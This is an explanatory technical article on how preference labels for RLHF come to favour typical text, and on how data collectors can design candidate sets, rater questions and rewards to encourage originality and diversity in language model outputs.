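# Designing preference data collection to reward novelty and range in language model outputs

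## How ordinary preference labels come to favour typical text

Preference data records which responses to a prompt people chose, or how they scored them. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which did much to make assistants such as ChatGPT possible. RLHF suits prompts on which one answer is plainly better than another. When the prompt asks for a story or a joke, a great many answers would do, but models trained this way tend to give the same few. Researchers call this mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model to name a US state, and it answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest.

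Several stages of training narrow what a model writes, some of them before preference labels are used, but the labels are the part that someone collecting data can change. Raters appear to prefer more predictable text even when it is no more useful, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong one in the model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

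Developers begin with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers. They then sample several responses to each prompt, usually from that model or a closely related one, and show a rater these responses, called the candidate set. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), raters most commonly record their preferences on a relative scale, for example five points from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers often then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response the rater preferred.

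*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which set the pattern for collecting preference labels. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, producing 6 to 36 pairs, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts and brainstorming another 11.2%, so more than half of the prompts probably had no single right answer.

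The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that predicts a score for any response. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of two gives it 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Each response's score does not depend on what else the language model has written, so the hundredth copy of a joke gets the same score as the first.

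Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. Left unrestrained, this would push the model towards odd text on which the reward model's scores are wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference training starts:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

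The KL divergence here is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged over the trained model's own responses. Its weight β is the KL coefficient, and a small β lets differences in reward dominate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves diversity and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers, but whether it does depends on what the reward contains.

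Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats β × log(trained probability / reference probability) as the score of a response, puts that score into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the language model directly on chosen and rejected responses. It is designed to reach the same optimum as training with a reward model on the same labels, so a bias in the labels carries over to the language model with either method. Academic groups often replace human raters with AI raters and measure similar performance, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

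### Originality, novelty, diversity and coverage

People who complain that models all write alike may mean several different things, and collecting preference data that improves one can leave the others unchanged. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, for example, a trained model answers the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times with the same pun, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

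Originality is a person's judgement of how uncommon and inventive a response is. A rater might score the mugging pun low and a line about cold brew taking a gap year higher. Novelty is a computed distance between a response and a stated collection of other responses, such as ten thousand jokes from the internet. The number depends on the collection, and a string of random words would score very high.

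Diversity is how much the responses in a set differ from one another, so five copies of the same pun have none. Coverage is the share of acceptable kinds of answer, or of the views people hold, that a set includes. To compute it, someone must first define the kinds, such as puns, mock error messages and jokes about the price.

Asking raters for originality does not by itself produce range. A model could tell every user the same brilliant joke, and each user would rate it as original even though the model's output had no diversity. Range does not guarantee originality either, since five worn-out jokes of five different kinds would score well on diversity and coverage but badly on originality.

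### Measuring the lean towards typical text

There are psychological reasons to expect typicality bias. People tend to like what they have met before (the mere-exposure effect), to take text that is easy to process as truer and better written, and to examine less critically whatever fits their existing picture of things. Zhang and colleagues turned this expectation into an equation for the reward that labels imply:

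r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y) + ε

Here u(y) is the true usefulness of response y, p(y) is the probability that a base model assigns to it, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to a given prompt. A base model has learned to predict an enormous body of text, so log p(y) is a measure of how typical the response is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

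To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed data that recorded usefulness separately from the overall verdict, so they used HelpSteer, a dataset built at NVIDIA (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A single 43-billion-parameter model had written four responses to each prompt, and annotators rated each response on its own. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry regression that predicted which response had the higher helpfulness score from the difference in average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of one).

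The fitted α was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points, from roughly 41% to 59%. A second fit, which used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness instead of matching on it, gave α values of 0.46 and 0.49.

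In this dataset, raters therefore do tend to give higher scores to more predictable text when correctness is equal. It is much less clear that this tendency is all bias. Annotators also scored coherence, which correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 and could still differ within the matched pairs. Wang and colleagues automatically measured the coherence of their own trained models' outputs by how well a base language model predicted the text, so one paper treats predictability as a measure of typicality and the other treats it as a measure of quality. HelpSteer includes the coherence scores, so an easy check would be to match the pairs on coherence as well.

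Length is another possible explanation. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found that likelihood per token can make short texts look unpredictable merely because they are short, because the opening tokens are always hard to guess and a short text has few others to bring down the average. A one-word story scored without its prompt had 6.2 nats of surprise per token (a nat is a unit of information), while ordinary stories scored with the prompt in front averaged about 2. They address this by putting the prompt first. Raters also tend to like longer answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that length confounds human preference labels generally. If longer responses are both easier to predict per token and better liked, some of α reflects a preference for length.

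Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. A linear term like α log p(y) does not show whether raters enjoy clichés or dislike garbled text. Many of HelpSteer's prompts also come from tasks such as summarising, rewriting and extracting, and include a reference passage. For those, a predictable response may be one that sticks to the passage, which is what the user wanted. The estimate gives little information about stories and jokes in particular.

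In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four more datasets (OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Skywork Preference). They counted how often the preferred response was also the more likely one under five smaller base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. They report an excess over chance of 4 to 12 points, but the lowest plotted value is 1.6 points above chance, which is within the margin of error of about two points for 2,500 pairs. These results are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer fit because the responses weren't matched on quality, so a response that is both better and more fluent counts as typicality bias. In UltraFeedback, the ratings also came from GPT-4 rather than a person.

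Preference labels may also favour the familiar style of particular model families. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a test for this bias in reward models. The test takes a response's length-adjusted likelihood under one model and subtracts its likelihood under a panel of models, which largely cancels out general predictability. The paper implicates the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are heavily represented in public preference data. All five base models in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues belong to these families.

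One result fits this account poorly. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training, and used the model from each stage both to write stories and to judge them. The writing became more predictable, but when the trained models judged which of two stories was better, none preferred the more predictable one by even a percentage point more than its base model did. If preference training had instilled a strong preference for typical text, we would expect some sign of it here. The study used only ten prompts and 7-billion-parameter models, and it could not rule out a shift of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. It therefore doesn't refute typicality bias, but it suggests caution about treating the labels as the main cause.

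### How a slight lean becomes a collapse

Suppose nevertheless that α is positive. What happens to the model follows from the training objective. Write p(y) for the reference model's probability of a response and q(y) for the trained model's. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) over responses drawn from q. Some rearranging turns this into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between q and the distribution p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best possible trained model is therefore

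q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now put in the biased reward. The noise ε is the same for every response to the prompt, so Z absorbs it. The typicality term becomes exp((α/β) log p(y)), which is just p(y) raised to the power α/β, and it combines with the p(y) already there:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · exp(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Where one response is much more useful than the rest, the second factor determines which response the trained model favours. Where many responses are equally useful, that factor is the same for all of them, so only p(y)^γ distinguishes them and typicality acts as a tiebreaker. Suppose the reference model produces three equally good coffee jokes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so that γ = 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives the trained model's probabilities, which are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

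| | Reference model (γ = 1) | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joke | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.994 |
| Second joke | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.006 |
| Third joke | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that five requests all return the first joke | 3% | 29% | 97% |

This can happen even if no rater disliked the third joke. A more accurate reward model would not help, since it would reproduce the raters' lean towards typical text more faithfully. Raising β brings γ back towards 1, but it also weakens the influence of real usefulness on the model's outputs.

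The formula needs a weight on the log-likelihood of the whole response, but the HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, is a weight on the average log-likelihood per token. It therefore has to be divided by the number of tokens in the response. For responses of 100 tokens, about the average in HelpSteer, this gives a γ of about 1.06 at β = 0.1, whereas the undivided estimate would give 6.7. The effect still need not be negligible. Two such responses one standard deviation apart in typicality differ by about 0.35 in reward, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical one by about 33.

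That figure is also only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues derived winners from scores that annotators gave to responses one at a time. A reward model trained on other raters' direct comparisons would have a different scale, so the same β would mean something different. The derivation also assumes that the model measuring typicality is the reference model. In practice the reference model has usually been fine-tuned on example answers, so the two factors do not merge into a single power. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size, which it predicts poorly.

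The reward model can add an error of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features that bias preference models and found that they correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's, so raters on the whole slightly disliked features that the models had learned to reward.

### Where a collector can intervene

Someone designing a collection to counter the lean can act at seven points, roughly in the order in which the data passes through them.

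1. The candidates. If all the responses to a prompt are near-copies, no label can favour the unusual one. One remedy is negatively correlated sampling, which generates candidates together so that including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.
2. The unit of judgement. Raters can score single responses, as in HelpSteer, or compare pairs, or judge whole sets. Only in a set can a rater see diversity or coverage.
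3. The question. In Open Assistant, an earlier dataset with separate scores for creativity, creativity correlated with overall quality at only 0.34, as Wang and colleagues report, so an overall verdict is a poor record of it.
4. The raters. A professional writer who has met the mugging pun many times may judge it differently from someone reading it for the first time.
5. The instructions, along with the time allowed and the layout of the screen. HelpSteer's guidelines defined five attributes in detail, and originality was not among them.
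6. Aggregation. A majority vote erases the minority who loved the odd response. A distributional label keeps the whole spread of raters' answers.
7. The reward. Developers can add credit for novelty or diversity to the score, subject to a quality floor, a minimum quality that a response must reach before novelty earns it anything. Without one, the random string of words would win.

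## Choosing the responses that raters will see

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that writes the candidates produces only the secular kind, the labels contain no comparison between the two, however many raters take part. Anything that two responses share cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, so comparing two secular replies doesn't show whether a rater would have preferred one that draws on faith.

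Developers usually generate candidates by temperature sampling, which means running a model several times on the same prompt with a setting, the temperature, that controls how random its word choices are. If the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, a set of n independent samples contains at least one such answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. An answer that turns up 4% of the time appears in about 15% of sets of four. To get it into 60% of sets, a developer would have to show raters 23 responses at a time. Developers can instead sample from several models, use base models, pay people to write responses, or have one model write its candidates together so that they differ.

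### One model or many

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how repetitive temperature sampling is. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every prompt 50 times. They then converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the similarity between embeddings, with 1 meaning identical. Across the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Doubling the temperature and switching to a sampling method designed for variety reduced that share only to about 61%.

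Developers often mix models to make the responses more varied, but different models can give similar answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes one such mix, a pool of 30 models from 12 families with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. In a study of how similar models' answers are, Jiang and colleagues found that the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%, not far from the similarity within a single model. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 1,250 responses described time as either a river or a weaver. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models on average.

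These similarity scores are hard to interpret on their own. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same prompt would score higher even if two people had written them, because they share a subject. Shared wording is stronger evidence that the models write alike. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to describe the same imaginary phone cases.

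Adding another model helps only if its habits differ from those of the models already used. If four models each give a certain kind of answer 4% of the time, the formula for independent samples shows that a set with one response from each will include that kind 15% of the time, the same as a set of four responses from one model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured how much using more than one model helps. Their metric is the total quality score of the distinct answers in a set, divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. They compared 18 open models on 1,000 prompts from real users, with 50 answers per prompt. The best single model scored 23.8%, and taking half the answers from each of the best two models raised this only to 25.6%. On a smaller collection of hand-written prompts, pooling two models lowered the score from 47.0%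 to 45.6%. Picking the best model for each of the real users' prompts would have scored 33.0%, but identifying that model requires sampling from all 18 and scoring the results. A classifier trained to predict the best model from the prompt reached 26.3%.

The best single model on the real users' prompts was one of the smallest, a version of OLMo-2 with a billion parameters. On held-out prompts, the top model gave about 43 distinct answers out of 50 with an average quality score of 3.0, while choosing a model at random for each prompt gave about 28 with an average of 3.7. Selecting candidates by this metric alone could fill the sets with mediocre responses.

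Some developers deliberately mix strong and weak models, which gives raters clear differences in quality to label. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes sets of five candidates whose generators range from a 14-billion-parameter model at low temperature to a 1.5-billion-parameter one. But data meant to reward range needs candidates that are similar in quality and different in kind, because otherwise the labels mostly record which response came from the stronger model.

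### What 15,000 people chose

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether the models' shared tendencies leave out answers that people want. They used the polling company YouGov to recruit nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for story ideas or a wedding toast, and chose one of four responses to each.

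Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four responses. One was its default answer, and it wrote the other three with instructions to reflect different values. The researchers selected and labelled these three. Two stood at opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. Most sets used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice and openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions).

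People within each country differed widely on both dimensions, but the five countries were similar to one another. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from several companies and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer leaned to one side or the other of the balanced response. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, nearly every model's average was both secular-rational and self-expressive, while only 41% of the participants' scores fell in that region.

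This 41% probably understates how popular the models are, because the researchers left out every choice of the default answer. Participants chose that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, when picking at random would give 25%. These rates are high partly because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked responses, so the sets often offered two answers of that kind. Even so, the default suited many people. The survey is good evidence that many people sometimes want something else, but weaker evidence of how many.

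### Writing the candidates together

Ordinary candidate sets rarely offer raters an alternative to the usual response. Zhang, Milli and colleagues generated sets of four responses by temperature sampling and checked whether at least one response in each set expressed a given value. On average across the models, 15% of sets included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

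They then tried negatively correlated sampling with a prompt that, apart from formatting instructions, said only "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the prompt named neither. When asked about procrastination with this prompt, GPT-4o wrote one friendly reply, one that offered to talk through the task, one that warned that chatting might be another delay, and one that praised slowing down.

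The method works because the model conditions each response on the earlier ones. The probability of a set is p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) and so on, while under independent sampling it is p(y₁) × p(y₂) × p(y₃) and so on. The instruction makes y₂ unlikely to be a near-copy of y₁. The models could already write the missing kinds of answer but seldom did so by default.

Generating candidate responses together, rather than independently, can lower their quality. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting several solutions to school maths problems from five Qwen3 models: sampling independently, asking for a list in one pass, and asking for one new solution at a time while showing the model its previous ones. With every model, the last two methods produced more varied wording and calculations than independent sampling.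 Accuracy usually stayed within a few points of independent sampling, but it fell from 94% to 73% when the 14-billion-parameter model added one solution at a time, and from 89% to 73% when another model wrote a list. The software that extracted the answers may account for some of these losses. Readers would be needed to notice when a story has been made worse for the sake of being different, because this is harder to detect than a mathematical error.

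Models asked for varied responses also tend to role-play. One of Llama's replies about procrastination began "As someone who values productivity". When Zhang, Milli and colleagues later collected labels from people, they told the model not to open with such phrases and to make each response understandable on its own.

Their evidence is about values, and they acknowledge that the case for the method is weaker beyond the two dimensions they tested. A collector who wants varied stories would have to ask for different premises, narrators or forms, and check whether the set contains them. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) describes a similar technique for questions about food and travel. Half of its candidate responses are ordinary samples. For the other half, the model first lists interests that the person asking might have, then writes a response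 for each.

### Testing what models learn from the candidates

More varied candidates are worth having only if training can use them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with the prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset whose 1,500 annotators talked to models largely about values and contested topics. They made three versions of the dataset, using only the first turn of each conversation:

- four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B;
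- the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models (an older group than the 21 in the survey);
- responses that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together, by negatively correlated sampling.

A GPT-4o judge, rather than a person, picked the response in each set that best expressed a target value, and the researchers repeated this for each of the four values. They then adapted two Llama models in four ways. The simplest was to put ten chosen responses in the prompt as examples. The other three were supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

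With temperature-sampled candidates, most of the fine-tuned models stayed fairly close to 50%. With candidates written together, fine-tuning usually reached about 70% to 90% for three of the values, but only 55% to 70% for secular-rational ones. The DPO results for the 8-billion-parameter model show the pattern:

| Target value | One model, sampled | 21 models, sampled | One model, written together |
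|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

Twenty-one models did a little better than one on the two values that models usually neglect, but much worse than one model with a better prompt. Candidates written together gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was putting examples of survival values in the smaller model's prompt.

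The DPO comparison is the cleanest because the GRPO runs also differed in their KL coefficient β, which the researchers adjusted for each run to stop the models from collapsing into refusals or other useless text. They mostly used 0.4 with temperature-sampled candidates, but 0.1 or less in six of the eight runs with candidates written together. Some of the GRPO improvement may therefore come from the weaker KL penalty.

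The experiment tests whether a model can learn a known preference from a given set of candidates, so it makes sense to use one judge for both labels and evaluation. If the model learns almost nothing even from perfectly consistent labels, the problem is the candidates. But the win rates measure only how strongly an answer expresses a value. They do not show that people would prefer the adapted models, or that one model would give a wider range of answers, since each was trained towards a single value.

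Zhang, Milli and colleagues then collected labels from people and released them as the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, nearly all in English. Annotators chose among four candidates and were told to follow their own opinions. In the first turn, three of the candidates were written together and the fourth was Llama's default answer. In later turns, annotators supplied their own prompts and all four candidates were written together. A written explanation of the choice accompanies 44% of comparisons, and 2,582 prompts have labels from at least ten people.

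The dataset also has gaps. All annotators needed some English because the task instructions were in English, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers therefore provide a subset of 2,215 people that is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. When generating the ready-made first-turn prompts, they excluded politics, health and several other sensitive subjects, on which people might disagree most.

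### Base models and human writers

Sampling from a base model is the easiest way to get unusual text. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The base model gave 8.13 distinct answers on average and the assistant 2.58. But a reward model gave the base model's answers an average score of 1.28, against 7.62 for the assistant's. The reward model may score typical text higher, though a gap this large probably also means that some of the base model's answers failed to address the prompt.

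Human judgements of poetry show a similar conflict. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had a base model and two assistants built from it write four-line poems on four everyday subjects. People made 720 pairwise comparisons of the poems, each for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. On every subject, the poem ranked most original came from the base model. One of its poems about coffee ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while an assistant wrote "In brewed aroma delight takes flight". But the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15 for preference. Originality had almost no correlation with preference (−0.08), and pleasantness had a modest one (0.34). These figures are rough because each model wrote only five poems on each subject.

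If a collector paired original but unpolished poems from a base model with polished ones and asked raters which was better, the original poems would mostly lose. Some would deserve to lose because they were clumsy, but the label does not include the reason. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs could learn that unusual imagery is bad. Collectors should therefore screen base-model text more strictly than other candidates and pair it with responses of similar fluency.

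Another option is to combine the two models. Wang, Yang and colleagues switch between them during generation. In one version, the assistant supplies function words such as "and" or "if", and the base model supplies other words wherever it gives no single next word a high probability. Their best version improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method. They built the method for answering users, and nobody appears to have tested it as a source of candidates for raters, but it could provide unusual responses that don't lose comparisons merely because of poor grammar.

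People are the other source of text outside the assistants' shared habits. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and a broad set of language models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after accounting for differences in structure. *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for such a comparison. Collectors can commission writing or use existing datasets, such as OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations, and those built from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

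Commissioning human answers to thousands of prompts is expensive, but a small set can show which kinds of answer are missing. Before their main survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had about 200 people in each country write the answers they would have liked to see for four prompts. They sorted these answers by the values expressed to decide which dimensions to study. Once researchers know which kinds of answer to ask for, a model can write more examples. *PLURAL* (2026) applies this idea to existing surveys, turning the answers of 100 respondents from 20 countries into synthetic preference examples.

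Showing raters outside candidates makes a preference for a new kind of answer measurable, but a slight preference will not make that kind common, because the reference model's probabilities still count in the earlier formula for the best possible trained model. Suppose the reference model writes one kind of answer a thousandth as often as another. At β = 0.1, the rare kind needs a lead of about 0.69 in reward to become equally common, which means that two-thirds of raters must prefer it. If only 55% prefer it, its frequency relative to the other kind rises from one in a thousand to about seven in a thousand.

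### More prompts or more responses per prompt

Larger sets of responses cost more to label, so a collector with a fixed budget must choose between many prompts with two responses each and fewer prompts with more responses. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared these options while holding the total number of labelled responses constant. For example, they compared four responses to each of 12,000 prompts with two responses to each of 24,000. Models trained on the larger sets scored higher in every setting they tried, by about 1 to 2.5 points on the reward model used for evaluation.

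Part of the explanation is that a ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so half as many prompts produce three times as many comparisons. If raters only pick a favourite from four, as in Community Alignment, each set gives three pairs, and half as many prompts produce one and a half times as many comparisons. The extra responses also came from two additional models, which added variety. The experiment is old by the field's standards. It used models with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters and labels from a reward model, and it did not measure whether the trained models wrote more varied text.

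Larger sets of responses also suit a collection meant to increase range, because a pair can include at most two kinds of answer. But four near-copies waste more of a rater's time than two do. It makes sense to spend the budget on larger sets only once the candidates differ substantially, and to keep enough prompts to cover the tasks that users bring.

### Building and checking a candidate set

These results suggest a procedure for building sets of four or five responses.

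1. List the kinds of answer that the prompt should attract. For a wedding toast, these might be a fond memory, gentle teasing and advice to the couple. Ask about twenty people to write their own answers, and add any kind that the list lacks.

2. Generate more candidates than raters will see. Four default answers and twelve written together in groups of four would be a reasonable start. The prompt should name the sort of variety wanted, such as different comic premises. Use base models or human writers for kinds that are still missing.

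3. Apply the quality floor to each response separately, before considering variety. A response passes if it answers the prompt, makes sense, is complete and gets checkable facts right. A reward model can help to find obvious failures, but it should not rank the responses that pass. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good.

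4. Sort the remaining responses by kind and keep one of each. *TaP* (2025) describes a large-scale version, in which 65 models answer each prompt and software groups the responses into five clusters by their embeddings. It keeps the response nearest the centre of each cluster, except that a response from GPT-4 always stays in to guarantee quality. The response nearest the centre tends to be the most typical of its cluster, so a random choice would suit this purpose better. A person should also check the groups: the classifier that Liu and colleagues used to decide whether two answers were equivalent agreed with human labels only 79% of the time on its original test set.

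5. Make length and layout similar across the set, so that raters do not choose on those grounds. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) describes training pairs matched to within five words. Include one default answer in each set, since it shows how often raters prefer the ordinary response when they have a real alternative.

6. Check the finished sets before paying for labels on all of them. Count how many contain each kind of answer, and compare this with temperature-sampled sets of the same size. Then give about a hundred sets to a few raters, hide where each response came from, and ask for the reasons behind their choices. If unusual responses lose because they are clumsy or incomplete, raise the quality floor and replace them. If raters call them well written and still choose something else, keep them in, because those labels record a real preference.

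## Asking raters to judge sets of responses

In Community Alignment, raters see four varied responses and pick a favourite. They are still judging single responses, because the label records only which one they preferred and would be the same if the other three had been copies of one another.

No number of such choices can express a preference for variety. Suppose jokes A and B are equally good, and a reader who wants two jokes would rather have one of each than two copies of either. If every response has its own score r and a set is worth the sum, then:

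- preferring {A, B} to {A, A} requires r(B) > r(A);
- preferring {A, B} to {B, B} requires r(A) > r(B).

A Bradley–Terry reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot represent a preference that depends on the other responses in the set, however many pairwise labels it learns from. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a model for a random digit. Nobody has a reason to prefer 3 to 5, but a model that answers 7 every time has failed.

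### Four possible questions

A collector who wants labels for sets can ask several different things.

- "Which set is more varied?" This is the direct question, but it leaves each rater to decide what counts as variety, and a set of random words could win.
- "Which set would you rather be given?" This comes closest to what a user wants. The answer mixes variety with quality, though, so four polished near-copies may beat a varied set with one dud, and the label does not show why.
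- "How many different ideas are here?" Raters can answer this for one set at a time. A count ignores balance: seven puns and one mock error message contain two ideas, and so do four of each.
- "Are these two the same idea?" This needs the least reading per judgement, but a set of four contains six pairs and a set of eight contains 28. The answers can also conflict, if a rater matches A with B and B with C but not A with C. Asking raters to sort the whole set into groups avoids the conflict and gives the count as well.

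### How well raters agree

Telling raters which kind of variety to judge can matter a great deal. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) built sets of images for which they knew the right answer. One set showed roses in eight colours, another showed eight kinds of red flower, and a third varied both colour and kind. If raters are asked about variety in colour, the all-red set should lose to either of the others.

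When the question did not mention colour, raters were right 30% of the time with four images per set and 27% with eight, about the rate expected from guessing. Mentioning colour raised accuracy to 83% for sets of four and 53% for sets of eight. Telling raters to count the colours before answering raised accuracy for sets of eight further, to 78%.

The main study therefore had raters count the values of a named attribute in each of two sets of eight images. They then chose the left set, the right set, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was above 0.8 for every pair of models. Final answers closely followed the counts in the pilot, so the high alpha mostly reflects agreement about counting. Raters can still undercount. In one set meant to show chairs in eight materials, every rater counted three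 or four because several of the materials looked alike.

Agreement is lower for text. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked five linguistically trained annotators which of two sets of four sentences was more diverse. All the sentences in a pair of sets had to use the same few words, such as "walk", "dog", "park" and "couple". Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.45. If raters chose the two sets about equally often, two raters agreed on roughly 73% of pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the average rater on 80.6%, so it may have matched individual people better than they matched each other, which can happen when a model's answers are close to the majority view.

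Wang, Yang and colleagues, whose method combines a base model with an assistant, had four expert annotators compare groups of three chatbot responses. The annotators agreed well about quality but less about diversity, where kappa was only 0.27. They also judged diversity of format and content separately. On prompts from real conversations, the combined model's groups beat the assistant's 73% of the time on format, 58% on content and 64% overall. Annotators who are asked about diversity in general may therefore be partly judging format.

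Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a similar problem when people compared two responses. Eight annotators rated how alike the responses in each pair were, and a day later rated their similarity in meaning and form separately. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. When annotators saw a pair again with the order reversed, they gave the same meaning rating in 19 of 24 cases and changed it by no more than a point in the rest. Each annotator seems to have had a stable standard for what counts as saying the same thing, but those standards differed, and a clearer definition might help annotators agree.

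Qiu and colleagues also took three pairs of responses with dissimilar content and gave both responses in each pair the same formatting features, such as headers and bullet points. Annotators rated these pairs as less similar in meaning than ordinary dissimilar pairs, but at least as similar overall. Three pairs are too few to measure the effect, but they support matching the responses' layout before asking raters to compare ideas.

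Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, tested whether raters' answers depend on how "different" is defined. They randomly split 22 annotators into two groups, which both labelled the same 105 pairs of responses "same" or "different". One group used a general definition, based on whether a user would probably find the responses meaningfully different. The other group's definition depended on the type of task, such as different creative elements for a story or different views for advice. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90.

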